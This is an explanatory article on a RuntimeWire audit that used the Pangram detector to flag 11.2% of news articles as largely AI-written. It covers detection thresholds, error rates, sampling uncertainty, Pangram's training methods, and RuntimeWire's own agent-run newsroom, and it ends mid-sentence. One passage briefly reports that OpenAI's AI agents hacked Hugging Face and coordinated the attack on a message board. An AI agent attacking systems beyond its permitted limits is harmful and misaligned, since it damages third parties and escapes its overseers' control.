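# The RuntimeWire audit that flagged 11.2% of news articles as largely AI-written

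## What does it mean to call a news article AI-written?

A news article is AI-written when a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, produced its wording, even if a person supplied the facts or ideas. It is AI-assisted when a person wrote the text and used AI for tasks such as research, transcription or editing. Detectors are programs that estimate, from the wording alone, whether a language model produced a text. For an audit published on 26 November 2026, the technology publication RuntimeWire used a commercial detector called Pangram, which rated 11.2% of the articles as at least half AI-written.

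Journalists mostly use AI for tasks other than writing. The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at the University of Oxford, found that 49% of UK journalists used AI for transcription or captions at least once a month, and 30% used it for checking grammar or copy-editing. Fewer used it for story research (22%), producing parts of an article, such as the headline (16%), or writing first drafts (10%).

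### One council story, from transcript to draft

Suppose a town council votes five to two to close the public swimming pool, and a reporter for the local paper has to write 600 words about the meeting by evening.

She starts with a recording, which software turns into a transcript. Some newsrooms go much further. The San Francisco Chronicle has a tool that checks government websites every hour for new meetings, transcribes them and alerts reporters when a chosen keyword comes up, according to an awards page of the Online News Association. Reporters can also search the transcript by asking questions, such as what a council member said about a given subject. None of this adds model-written sentences to the story. The quotations are still the councillors' words, apart from any transcription errors.

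Suppose a reporter wants to know how much repairs to the town pool will cost. She uploads the town's 300-page budget, asks a model to find the repair bill, checks the page and writes the sentence herself. This counts as AI assistance. If she pasted the model's summary of the budget into her story, that text would be AI-written, even though she was only doing research at the time.

After writing a 600-word article herself, a reporter asks an AI model for a headline and uses one of its five suggestions, which is eight words long. She also asks for a grammar check, and the model changes a verb and two commas.

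At the next step, the model starts writing part of the story itself. Her paragraph on the pool's history is flat, so she pastes it in and asks for a better version. The model keeps her facts but rewrites the sentences. A detector that picks up the difference will now report the article as mixed, meaning that it finds both human-written and AI-written passages.

On a busier evening she might give the model her notes and the transcript and ask for 600 words. The whole article is then AI-written, even if she spent two days outside the pool interviewing swimmers and checks every figure before it is published.

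Cleveland.com works in roughly this way. The Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a "rewrite desk" where a chatbot turns reporters' material into articles, which the reporters and a desk specialist then check. The editor, Chris Quinn, set up the desk so that reporters would spend more time gathering information and less time typing.

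### Where correcting shades into rewriting

AI editing ranges from grammar checks to full rewrites, with no sharp line between them. In the technical notes to version 3.0 of its detector, Pangram describes a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro that ChatGPT edited under different instructions. The detector scored each result from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The version cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52 and was labelled lightly edited. The instruction "Make the language more vibrant" resulted in a score of 0.79, labelled moderately edited. A rewrite in the style of Ishiguro scored 0.89 and was labelled fully AI, although a person had written the original paragraph.

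Researchers have tried to divide this range of AI involvement into levels. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) starts from human-written texts, including 600 BBC news articles, and has models produce three versions of each. For the lightest version, the model edits sentence by sentence, making minimal surface changes. For the middle version, it has the full original and may restructure sentences and vary the style. For the heaviest, it gets only a short opening and writes the rest. This last case is close to the example of the reporter on a busy evening, except that she gives the model notes.

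How a detector treats light AI editing matters to a reporter who used AI only to fix her commas. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detection in scientific writing, includes results for EditLens, the research model that Pangram 3.0 builds on. EditLens flagged 7.8% of passages after an extremely minor AI polish, 12.9% after a minor one and 65.1% after a major one. Most lightly polished passages therefore passed as human, as did about a third of the heavily polished ones.

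Machine translation fits the definitions badly. A model produces every word of the translated article, but a person may have written the original without AI help. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) notes that Pangram's maker treats AI translations as outside the scope of version 4.1.

Editing can also mix a reporter's words with a model's so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. This happens when the reporter writes a short draft and asks the model to add detail throughout, because every sentence then combines her meaning with the model's phrasing. If the model instead rewrites one paragraph out of eight, a detector can look for the boundary. Pangram designed version 3.0 for the thoroughly mixed kind of text, so it returns a degree of AI involvement.

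### What a detector has to go on

A detector's input is the finished text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "genesis" for the history behind a text: which words came from a person, a model, or both, and what instruction produced them. This history is usually not recorded, so the researchers had to build a text editor that logged every change and every request to the model while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts. Newspaper websites don't include such a log. A detector cannot determine from the published council story who attended the meeting, who checked the repair bill against the budget, or whether an editor approved the text.

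Las Vergnas imagines two researchers. One has a model construct an argument and accepts the result more or less unread. The other builds and tests the same argument in a long exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write up the argument, and they get identical wording. No detector could tell the two apart from that text, however fine its categories. CJR reports that at Cleveland.com, a story from the rewrite desk normally carries only the reporter's byline, but a reporter who merely forwarded a press release or a meeting transcript shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk". Detectors don't examine the byline, which is what distinguishes a story based on days of reporting from one based on a forwarded file.

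Human wording doesn't show how a story was reported either. A reporter could ask a chatbot what happened at a meeting and write up the answer in her own words without checking it, and a detector would probably rate the story human-written. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) found a milder case in their audit of 186,000 US newspaper articles, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Pangram rated an article in the Calexico Chronicle as human-written, but a quotation in it appeared to be AI-generated. Somebody had probably sent the quotation to the reporter, who may not have known that AI was involved.

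It is even harder to determine how mixed texts were produced. Russell and colleagues say they cannot infer what role AI played in them, only that some passages were classified as human-written and others as AI-written. Their paper opens with a disclaimer that they make no definitive claim about the authorship of any article.

A recent dispute shows why they were careful. In November 2026, readers ran a New York Times guest essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert through Pangram, which classified more than 70% of the text as AI-generated. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, repeated the test and got the same result. Alpert denied using AI and said he had revised the piece several times with the paper's editors. The percentage cannot settle the dispute because it is the detector's estimate of how much of the wording is a model's,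 not how much of the work a model did. Drafts and edit histories would be better evidence, though Las Vergnas concedes that these records are always partial.

### Thresholds, flags and errors

Whether an article counts as AI-written depends on thresholds set by both the detector's maker and whoever runs the audit. The maker sets cut-offs for scoring the wording of a passage. In Pangram 3.3, a score up to 0.25 means human, a score between 0.25 and 0.75 means light or moderate AI assistance, and a score of 0.75 or higher means AI (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026). Pangram splits longer documents into segments and classifies each one, so one article can get several classifications (Pangram, 2025). The auditor then chooses a threshold for the whole article, which is the share of AI text needed to flag it and include it in the count.

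Dycke and colleagues write the rule for a whole document as a simple inequality. Label the text AI if

AI words ÷ all words ≥ τ

where τ, the threshold, lies between 0 and 1. (They count tokens, the word-pieces that models work with.) If the rewritten paragraph in the council story runs to 90 of the 600 words, the ratio is 0.15. RuntimeWire's rule corresponds to τ = 0.5, so it would leave the story out. A rule that counts any AI passage at all would put it in. Dycke and colleagues complain that research on detection often leaves this threshold unstated, and that the same text, with the same history, can be acceptable under one definition and unacceptable under another. The ratio in their formula also comes from a known history. An audit has only the detector's estimate of it.

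Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) classes a book as having "substantial" AI text if Pangram labels more than 25% of its passages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The news site Semafor used a threshold of 80% when it checked a month of guest columns in the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and the New York Times. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), 10 of 310 columns (3.2%) passed that threshold. Another 40 were partly AI-generated. If Semafor had counted every column with some AI text, it would have reported 50 of 310 (16.1%).

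A detector will wrongly flag some human-written articles and miss some AI-written ones. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of AI-written texts it correctly flags. In an invented example, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% checks 1,000 articles, 900 written by people and 100 by a model. It flags 9 of the human-written articles and 90 of the AI-written ones. An audit using this detector would report 99 flags, or 9.9%, which is very near the true 10% even though 9 of the flags are wrong and the detector missed 10 AI-written articles.

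If the same detector checks 1,000 articles of which a model wrote only 10, it catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990. The audit then reports that about 1.9% of the articles are AI-written when the true share is 1%, and more than half of its flags are wrong. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but mistakes make up more of its flags because AI-written articles are rarer.

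The two rates also change with the threshold. A stricter rule will usually flag fewer human writers by mistake but miss more AI text. The detection rate also depends on how mixed verdicts are counted. When the research institute Epoch AI tested Pangram on text from models imitating particular authors, the rate was 89.9% with "Mixed" counted as a miss and 93.9% with it counted as a catch.

### Which articles go into the count

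An audit's sample is the set of articles it runs through the detector. News publications carry several kinds of article. Staff articles come from journalists the publication employs, and contributor content comes from outside authors such as guest columnists, executives and freelancers. Paid content is material that an advertiser or sponsor pays the publication to run. Syndicated copy comes ready-made from a news agency, a sister paper or a columnist's syndicate, and may appear in dozens of places at once.

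The percentage an audit reports depends on its mix of articles. Russell and colleagues compared opinion pieces with other articles in the same three national newspapers over the summer of 2025. Pangram detected AI text in 4.56% of the opinion pieces, many of them by guest writers, and in 0.71% of the other articles. A sample with equal numbers of each would give about 2.6%. In their wider sample, the share also varied with circulation, from 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 to 9.3% at smaller ones. Syndication affects the result too, since an AI-written column that runs in 30 papers counts as one article or 30, depending on whether the auditor removes duplicates.

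Reported rates are higher for press releases than for news articles. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), written for Pangram Labs, reports AI-generated text in 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026. Companies pay PR Newswire to distribute their announcements, so the figure describes corporate publicity and would be relevant to a news audit only to the extent that publications reprint the releases.

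Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports on a study by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language pages from a public archive of the web and found that about half of new articles were primarily AI-generated. Its threshold looks much like RuntimeWire's, since it counts an article when most of the text is classified as AI. But it includes AI-assisted text in that total, and its sample includes blog posts and listicles from anyone with a website.

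## What did RuntimeWire count, and what did it find?

RuntimeWire published its audit on 26 November 2026 under the byline "RuntimeWire Research". It ran 1,282 news articles through the AI detector Pangram and counted those that Pangram rated as at least half AI-written. It found 144, or 11.2% of the sample.

Some of the other 1,138 articles may also contain AI text. An article that Pangram rated 45% AI-written would fall below the half-AI threshold and be counted with articles that had no AI text. In Semafor's check of guest columns, partly AI-written pieces below the 80% threshold outnumbered the flagged ones four to one. RuntimeWire's threshold is lower, so the unflagged group covers a narrower range of scores, but the public page doesn't give the number of mixed articles in it.

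The 11.2% also doesn't measure how much of the wording came from a model. If all the articles were the same length, that share could be anywhere from 5.6% to almost 56%. It would be 5.6% if each of the 144 articles were exactly half AI-written and the rest contained no AI text, and almost 56% if the 144 were entirely AI-written and every other article fell just short of half. The true share is probably much nearer the low end, because most news articles seem to contain no detectable AI text. Russell and colleagues found some in only about 9% of the newspaper articles they checked.

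### Staff, contributors and advertisers

After the count, RuntimeWire did a further review that separated staff reporting, contributor and paid content, public AI use, and unresolved policy questions. The public page lists these categories but doesn't show how many of the 144 flagged articles fall into each.

The division matters because a flag on a staff reporter's story raises different questions from a flag on a sponsor's advertisement. An editor assigns the staff story and can ask the reporter for notes and drafts. A sponsored article may arrive finished from a marketing department, and the publication may never learn how it was written. Readers who hear that 11.2% of news articles are largely AI-written will probably think of staff stories.

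The same 11.2% overall rate could come from very different rates for staff reporting and outside material. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 of the 1,282 articles were staff reporting and 282 were contributor or paid content. If 100 of the 144 flagged articles were outside material, the rate there would be 35.5%, against 4.4% for staff reporting. If only 30 were, the rates would be 10.6% and 11.4%. In the first case, the problem would lie mostly with the people who commission guest columns and sell sponsored space, while in the second it would extend to the newsroom as well. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many articles RuntimeWire checked in each category and how many it flagged.

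"Public AI use" presumably covers publications that openly say they use AI to write, so a flag there could simply confirm what the publication has already told its readers. "Unresolved policy questions" presumably covers cases where outsiders cannot tell whether the AI text broke the publication's own rules. Semafor's check includes a case where the rule is clear. The New York Times does not allow outside writers to develop or draft their essays with AI, and Pangram flagged a guest essay that the paper ran on 2 August by Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency. If the flag was right, somebody broke the rule. At a publication with no public rule on guest writers, the same flag would not show whether anyone had done anything wrong.

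The categories can also overlap. A sponsor's article in a publication that openly uses AI belongs under two of them, and so does a staff story at a paper with a vague policy. RuntimeWire doesn't explain on its public page which category takes precedence, so even a published breakdown would need a note on how it sorted such cases.

### What is public about the audit

The full report is behind a paywall, so subscribers may be able to see some of the missing details. The table lists the details a reader needs to interpret the 11.2% figure and shows whether the public page includes each one.

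| Item | Why it matters | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles checked and flagged | They give the percentage | Yes: 1,282 and 144 |
| Threshold for a flag | A lower one counts more mixed texts | Yes: at least half AI-written |
| Detector | Detectors make different errors | Yes: Pangram |
| Detector version | Scores change between versions | No |
| Outlets | AI use varies widely between publications | No |
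| How RuntimeWire chose the articles | It determines what the sample represents | No |
| Publication dates | AI use changes over time | No |
| Minimum length | Short texts give a detector less to work with | No |
| Flags in each category | Staff and sponsored articles raise different questions | No, only the category names |
| Articles and their scores | Others could repeat the test | No |

RuntimeWire doesn't appear to have released a dataset or a separate methods note either. By contrast, Graphite, the marketing agency that estimated the share of AI-generated articles on the web, explained in a few lines which pages it counted. According to Axios, the pages had to be at least 100 words long, carry a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and count as an article or a listicle. Graphite ran them through the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks.

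Graphite's study also shows that a sample needs dates, because the share of AI-generated articles can change quickly. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, then stayed at around half from early 2025. During the fast rise, two audits using identical methods a year apart would have reported very different figures. RuntimeWire's 11.2% describes a single month if its articles all came from one recent month, but it is an average that may be out of date if they came from several years.

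The newspaper study by Russell and colleagues has its own website, AI News Audit, whose *Updates* (2026) records that the project added articles published up to 12 June 2026, moved to Pangram 3.3 and re-scored both of its datasets with the new version. Without the re-scoring, an apparent rise in AI text over time could have come from the change of detector. The project also put its recent-news data online for anyone to download.

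An auditor can reasonably withhold a list of flagged articles because some flags may be wrong, and a wrongly flagged reporter would have to defend work she wrote herself. AI News Audit reduced this risk by replacing each author's name with an alias that stays the same across that author's articles. Researchers can then see whether the flags cluster around a few writers without learning their names from the dataset. RuntimeWire could do the same, or publish only the list of outlets and the number of articles from each.

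Naming particular articles lets the people responsible reply. Semafor named Easterly's essay and a Washington Post column about AI cheating at universities, among others. Easterly did not respond, and a Times spokesperson didn't comment on the finding, but both had a specific claim they could have disputed. No outlet seems to have replied publicly to RuntimeWire's audit, but their silence is weak evidence of anything because the audit's public page doesn't identify the articles.

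### How far chance could move the figure

Suppose first that RuntimeWire drew its 1,282 articles at random from a much larger pool, with every article equally likely to be picked. A second draw would probably have produced a slightly different number of flags, say 139 or 151. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a share p in a sample of n articles it is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.112 × 0.888 ÷ 1,282) ≈ 0.0088

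or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives 9.5% to 13.0%. Wilson's method, a refinement that works better for small percentages, moves this slightly, to between 9.6% and 13.1%. If somebody repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the share that Pangram would flag in the whole pool. The calculation covers only the luck of the draw, so wrong flags and missed AI text are a separate source of error.

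News audits usually choose a set of outlets and take a batch of articles from each. Articles in a batch resemble one another because they share editors, an owner, an AI policy and often a few regular freelancers. If 20 articles from a paper that forbids AI show no sign of AI writing, a 21st adds little information. A sample built this way is therefore only as informative as a smaller sample of articles drawn individually from one pool.

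Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, two articles from the same outlet are no more alike than two from different outlets. At ρ = 1, all the articles from an outlet get the same result, and checking more than one is a waste of effort. With m articles per outlet, the uncertainty (measured as variance, the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

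1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the audit took, for example, about 32 articles from each of 40 outlets and ρ was 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 31 × 0.1 = 4.1, so the 1,282 articles would carry about as much information as 313 independent ones. The standard error would roughly double, from 0.88 to 1.79 percentage points, and the 95% interval would widen to about 7.7% to 14.7%.

A correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between outlets. It would arise, for example, if one outlet in five had a flag rate of about 31% and the rest had about 6%. Such differences are plausible, since Russell and colleagues found AI text concentrated in smaller local outlets and within certain ownership groups. The interval would be 8.5% to 14.0% at ρ = 0.05 and 5.7% to 16.8% at ρ = 0.3. Choosing between these values of ρ requires the results for each outlet.

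Both calculations assume that the articles or outlets were chosen at random. If RuntimeWire picked the outlets by hand, neither interval applies to news in general, because the formulas don't correct for deliberate selection. For example, Russell and colleagues found a rate of 1.7% at large newspapers and 9.3% at smaller ones. An auditor who drew 1,282 articles from the large papers would expect an interval of roughly 1.0% to 2.4%, and one who drew the same number from the small papers would expect about 7.7% to 10.9%. Neither interval would describe newspapers as a whole, and drawing ten times as many articles from the same papers would only make it narrower.

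The articles' topics could skew the result in the same way. Russell and colleagues found AI text more often in some topics, including weather and technology. RuntimeWire covers technology start-ups, and an editor listing news outlets tends to start with the ones he reads. If the sample leaned towards technology publications, the flag rate would probably be higher than in a sample representative of news as a whole.

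None of this changes the fact that Pangram flagged 144 of the 1,282 articles RuntimeWire checked. That count needs no confidence interval. The uncertainty arises when someone applies the 11.2% figure to news articles in general.

### A newsroom of one person and many agents

RuntimeWire, which ran the audit, itself publishes AI-written news. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as one of about 30 outlets worldwide that have built their whole workflow around AI. Ryan Merket, a technologist with two decades in start-ups, founded it in May 2026 and is its editor-in-chief. AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, do the research and drafting. Merket calls RuntimeWire a "one-person newsroom" in an email that the technology journalist Mathew Ingram quotes in his newsletter.

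RuntimeWire became widely known in August through a story about OpenAI. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI gave new details of how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had discussed the attack with one another on a message board. RuntimeWire had nobody there, but Merket saw on X that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had posted a photo with a QR code for the talk's live captions. He captured a transcript and put it into his system, which, he told Gizmodo, "researched, drafted, edited, and fact-checked the story". It was online about six minutes later.

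WIRED had a reporter at the conference but published more than three hours after RuntimeWire. The magazine then profiled the site. In the profile, Kate Knibbs writes that RuntimeWire "didn't have any writers at all" and that Merket puts his name on what his "synthetic team churns out" (quoted in Roush, 2026, *When an AI news site breaks a story*). Merket told her he had hurried because he knew reporters in the audience were after the same story.

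The scoop still depended on a person, because Merket noticed the captions and, according to Kahn, judged that the disclosure was newsworthy. Other AI newsrooms leave even that judgment to software. At Redazione Zero, an Italian site in Kahn's article, agents choose, write and check the news, and the publisher does not approve stories before they go out.

It's less clear how much of the rest Merket reads. RuntimeWire reports 5,537 stories in its first six months, or about 30 a day. In one 30-day period it published 1,475 articles, of which about 466 had an automatic-publication timestamp, which the system adds when it publishes an article by itself. The other 68.4% had no such timestamp, but RuntimeWire cautions that this doesn't prove a person reviewed them.

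Merket could skim all the articles without a timestamp, but he could hardly check them all closely while running the company. There are about 1,009 of them, or 34 a day. At five minutes each, he would spend nearly three hours reading every day, with no days off. At 15 minutes, which is still quick for checking a story against its sources, he would need more than eight hours. In one week described in WIRED's profile, he published over 80 articles while managing the site by text message from a campsite in Big Bend National Park.

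Merket's view of his job fits these numbers. He told Kahn that his editorial responsibility "begins before an article even exists", when he builds the system, sets its standards and decides what it may publish automatically. If a story turns out to be wrong, he said, "it is my problem to fix". On this view, an editor can control a publication without reading every line.

RuntimeWire's public description of its process is less direct. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* quotes the ethics section of the site, which lists monitoring sources, transcribing, summarising long documents and "the grunt work of research" as uses of AI, and adds that "the pipeline starts and ends with people". Those tasks would make the articles AI-assisted, but by Merket's account the system drafted the text of the Black Hat story, which makes that article AI-written. The claim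 that the pipeline ends with people is also hard to reconcile with the 466 articles that the system published automatically, unless it refers to the person who wrote the rules.

### Two reviews of RuntimeWire's journalism

In *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, Ingram calls the Black Hat story "clear, comprehensive, and well-written", and better than much of what human technology reporters produce. He writes that he would not have known a machine wrote it, and he doubts that the best reporters he has worked with could have produced even a paragraph of it in six minutes. He was also impressed by long articles on X's lawsuit against a former manager and a lawsuit over an Apple engineer's dismissal, because they included excerpts from the court documents.

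Gizmodo called the same article's tone "rather flat and mechanical". It said the article gave a play-by-play of events with none of the insight or investigative depth expected of human newsrooms, and compared the product to fast food because it sacrificed quality for speed. The two reviewers disagree about the prose, but their descriptions of the work are compatible. RuntimeWire's system quickly turned a transcript that already contained the news into a full article. The lawsuits also came with documents to work from.

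An audit needs other skills. Somebody has to decide which outlets to sample and whether a guest column counts as news, and then write those decisions down. Transcripts don't contain the answers, and speed doesn't help. The byline doesn't show who made the decisions for this audit. Kahn reports that all of RuntimeWire's bylines are Merket's, because he answers for every story, but the audit is credited to "RuntimeWire Research". Agents may well have drafted it, as they draft most of what the site publishes.

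### RuntimeWire's interest in the answer

RuntimeWire stands to gain from a high figure. If one in nine articles at other publications is largely AI-written, RuntimeWire's methods look less unusual, and its openness about using AI compares well with rivals that may be hiding it. It competes with human newsrooms for readers and has published a comparison of its quality with theirs. Merket has pitched the site to journalists as a test of whether a newsroom like his can produce useful journalism. A striking percentage is good publicity for that argument and for a paid report.

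The low cost of its articles gives RuntimeWire a further reason to want AI writing accepted. Ingram repeats Merket's statement to WIRED that the site costs about $100 a day to run. It published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or about 21 a day, which works out at under $5 each. No newsroom that pays reporters can match that cost. The main threat to such a business is that readers or advertisers will reject AI-written news, which is less likely if they believe they have already been reading it everywhere.

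The use of an outside detector counts in the audit's favour. Pangram Labs built and trained the software, so RuntimeWire could not adjust the scores to suit itself. Pangram would presumably also flag most of RuntimeWire's own articles, so RuntimeWire might have been expected to attack detectors as unreliable. Now that it has relied on Pangram, it would find it awkward to dismiss the tool later. Pangram Labs does have a financial interest, because it sells more detection when people believe that AI text is widespread.

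Using an independent detector also makes only the scoring independent of the auditor. The auditor still decides which outlets to include, which months to cover, how to treat sponsored articles and where to set the threshold, and each choice can raise or lower the result. A sample heavy with small sites and paid content would probably produce a higher figure than one drawn from large national newspapers, even with the same detector. The public page omits these choices. Nothing public suggests that RuntimeWire made them in bad faith, but readers can't check.

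RuntimeWire has, to its credit, been fairly open about its own production. It publishes its operating statistics, and Merket told Ingram that it published only 2.3% of the 71,796 stories its system wrote in those 11 weeks. Ingram admired Merket for publicising the site's misses as well as its successes. The warning about timestamps is perhaps the best example of this openness, because RuntimeWire could have presented the 68.4% as the share of articles that a person had reviewed, and few readers would have noticed the mistake.

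That openness concerns the newsroom, but the audit's methods need their own explanation. It would be most useful for RuntimeWire to publish the web addresses of all 1,282 articles, including those Pangram did not flag. Anyone could then see which outlets it chose, sort the articles into staff, contributor and paid content, and run them through Pangram or a rival detector. When readers questioned Jonathan Alpert's essay in the Times, a journalist could repeat the Pangram test because she knew which essay to check.

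## How does Pangram decide that a text is AI-written?

Pangram is a neural network that learned to tell human from AI wording by comparing examples of each. It splits a long article into segments, scores each one, and turns the scores into a share of AI text. RuntimeWire counted an article as largely AI-written when that share was at least half.

### Why predictability was a poor test

Many earlier detectors measured how predictable a text is to a language model. A model writes by calculating how likely each possible next token is, given the words so far, and it usually picks a likely one. Its output should therefore surprise another model less than a person's writing does. The standard measure is perplexity. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

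perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 50 if every token had a probability of one in fifty. These detectors flag texts with low perplexity. The original version of GPTZero, a commercial rival of Pangram, also measured how much perplexity varied along the text. DetectGPT, an academic method, made small changes to a passage and measured how much less probable they made it, because such changes tend to lower the probability of AI text more than that of human text.

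But people write predictable prose too. A death notice that begins "Funeral services will be held Saturday at" follows a formula that local papers have used for decades, and a language model can predict most of it. Match reports, weather forecasts and police logs are similarly formulaic. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the extreme example of the Declaration of Independence. It is in language models' training data, so they can predict it very well, and a perplexity detector therefore classifies it as AI-written. Emi and Spero also cite research that found commercial detectors biased against non-native English writers, perhaps because these writers use simpler language.

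These detectors also need the probabilities that the writing model assigned to its words. Companies with closed models don't usually share them, so the detector has to substitute another model. Emi and Spero suspect that this is why GPTZero did better in their tests on text from open models than on text from GPT-4. They were selling a competing product, but the problem with formulaic prose follows from how these detectors calculate their scores.

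Pangram's approach reduces that problem but does not eliminate it. In their notes on version 3.3, Masrour and colleagues warn that templated writing, instructions and bullet-point lists are still more likely than other text to produce false positives.

### Learning from matched pairs

Emi and Spero, the founders of Pangram Labs, trained their network on pairs of texts. They started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, so that little AI text could have slipped in. More than half were reviews of products and businesses, and 500,000, or under 2%, were news articles.

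For each human document in the training set, a language model wrote a counterpart on the same subject and of about the same length. Emi and Spero call this counterpart a synthetic mirror. For a restaurant review, the model got the restaurant's name, the star rating and the word count. For a student essay, it first suggested a title and then wrote an essay to fit. Sometimes it also got the opening sentences of the original, which made its style more like the human author's and the pair harder to tell apart. The counterpart of the council story would be a 600-word news article about a vote to close a town swimming pool.

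The matching matters because a network will use any difference that separates the two groups. If all the human texts were long reports on local politics and all the AI texts were short answers about cooking, the network could get a perfect score just by telling cooking from politics, but it would be useless on a newspaper. Emi and Spero also removed giveaways such as "Sure! Here is an essay", since a writer would delete these before publishing.

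The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers to produce a single output. According to Pangram's website, that output was 0 for human or 1 for AI in an early version. The output doesn't include reasons, so a reporter whose story is flagged cannot tell from it why.

Some of the patterns such a network can use are easy to see. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. People also write "notably", but a network trained on whole passages can weigh such words against the surrounding text.

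Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text, and even with 100,000 the accuracy stayed below 98%. Emi and Spero's explanation is that most examples are so easy that the network learns nothing further from them. They therefore searched for difficult ones, a technique called hard negative mining:

1. Train the network on a starting set of about 360,000 examples.
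2. Run it over the pool of human documents. Since people wrote all of these, every "AI" verdict is a mistake.
3. Take up to 10,000 of the mistakes from each kind of text, and have language models write a mirror of each.
4. Add the misclassified documents and their mirrors to the training set, train again, and repeat the process for as long as the network improves.

The third step needs the mirrors too. If the network had wrongly flagged a thousand human-written death notices and only those were added to its training data, labelled human, it might learn to label every death notice human. Pairing each one with an AI-written notice means the network has to learn to tell them apart by their wording.

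Emi and Spero held back about 4 million human documents from this process for testing. On the news articles among them, the false positive rate fell from 0.55% to 0.001%. Errors on email also fell, even though they had deliberately left email out of the training set, which suggests the network had learned something more general than a list of exceptions.

### Measuring how much a model edited

A network trained only on human texts and AI texts has no suitable label for a human paragraph that a language model has polished. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem because people often ask language models to edit their text rather than write something new. Pangram has used the method since version 3.0.

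In training, the researchers have both the human original and the version that a model edited, so they can measure how far apart the two are. *SnapJudge* describes the procedure. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine distance between the two lists, u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

If the edit changes nothing, the distance is 0. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but this example uses two. If the original is (1, 0) and the edited version is (0.8, 0.6), then u · v is 0.8, both vectors have length 1, and the distance is 0.2. Thai and colleagues checked measures of this kind against human annotators' judgments.

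They then trained a network to predict the amount of editing from the edited text alone. In the tests reported in *SnapJudge*, the correlation between EditLens scores and the measured degree of editing averaged 0.65, where 1 would mean that the detector ranked every text correctly.

A single score also combines two kinds of change. *MixDetect* (2026) separates the scope of editing (how much of a text a model changed) from its intensity (how heavily it changed those parts) and multiplies the two to get the overall amount. Heavy editing of half an article (0.5 × 0.4) and light editing of all of it (1 × 0.2) both come to 0.2, though an editor would probably want to distinguish them.

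Pangram trained the network for version 3.0 on hundreds of editing instructions, such as "Make this more casual". That version has four labels, which *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) defines for its successor. Human-written text may include extremely minor AI help. Lightly AI-assisted text has had its grammar or phrasing changed, or has been translated. In moderately AI-assisted text, the model may have restructured passages, changed the tone or added details. Fully AI-generated text includes drafts written by a model and human drafts that a model rewrote so heavily that it became the main author.

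Pangram's "AI-assisted" therefore refers only to wording, so it doesn't cover a reporter who uses AI for research and writes the story herself.

The definition of fully AI-generated text can also surprise people who consider themselves the author. Pangram rated a Washington Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as 100% AI-written. Schnell told Semafor that he wrote the essay from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Pangram may have been wrong, but his account and the label could both be right if the refining included rewriting most of the sentences.

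Pangram Labs concedes that the boundaries between its categories are "more of an art than a science", according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. When version 3.0 was released, paying customers saw all four categories, while free users saw lightly assisted text labeled "Human" and moderately assisted text labeled "AI-generated".

### From segments to a percentage

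Pangram 3.1 can process 1,024 tokens at once, or very roughly 750 English words. Emi and colleagues describe a two-pass procedure for longer texts. The software first cuts the text into overlapping windows of a fixed size and scores each one. It then returns to places where the result is uncertain or neighbouring windows have conflicting scores, and cuts finer windows there to find where the text changes from human-written to AI-written. It assigns the scores to sentences and joins neighbouring sentences with similar scores into segments. Finally, it smooths out isolated outliers and adjusts the scores in favour of "human", because the company considers it worse to flag human writing as AI than to miss AI writing.

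Pangram cannot pick out single sentences because its resolution is about 75 words. If human and AI sentences alternate within a paragraph, it may label the whole paragraph AI-assisted.

Many news articles are too short for the two-pass procedure. The articles in the main sample of Russell and colleagues averaged 787 tokens, and an article of that length would fit into one window of version 3.1. The software would apparently give it a single label, so its AI share would be either 0% or 100%, and a threshold of 50% would give the same result as one of 80%.

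Longer articles can get a mixed result. Suppose Pangram divides a 1,500-word feature into ten segments of 150 words each and rates six as AI-generated, one as moderately AI-assisted and three as human-written. The AI share is

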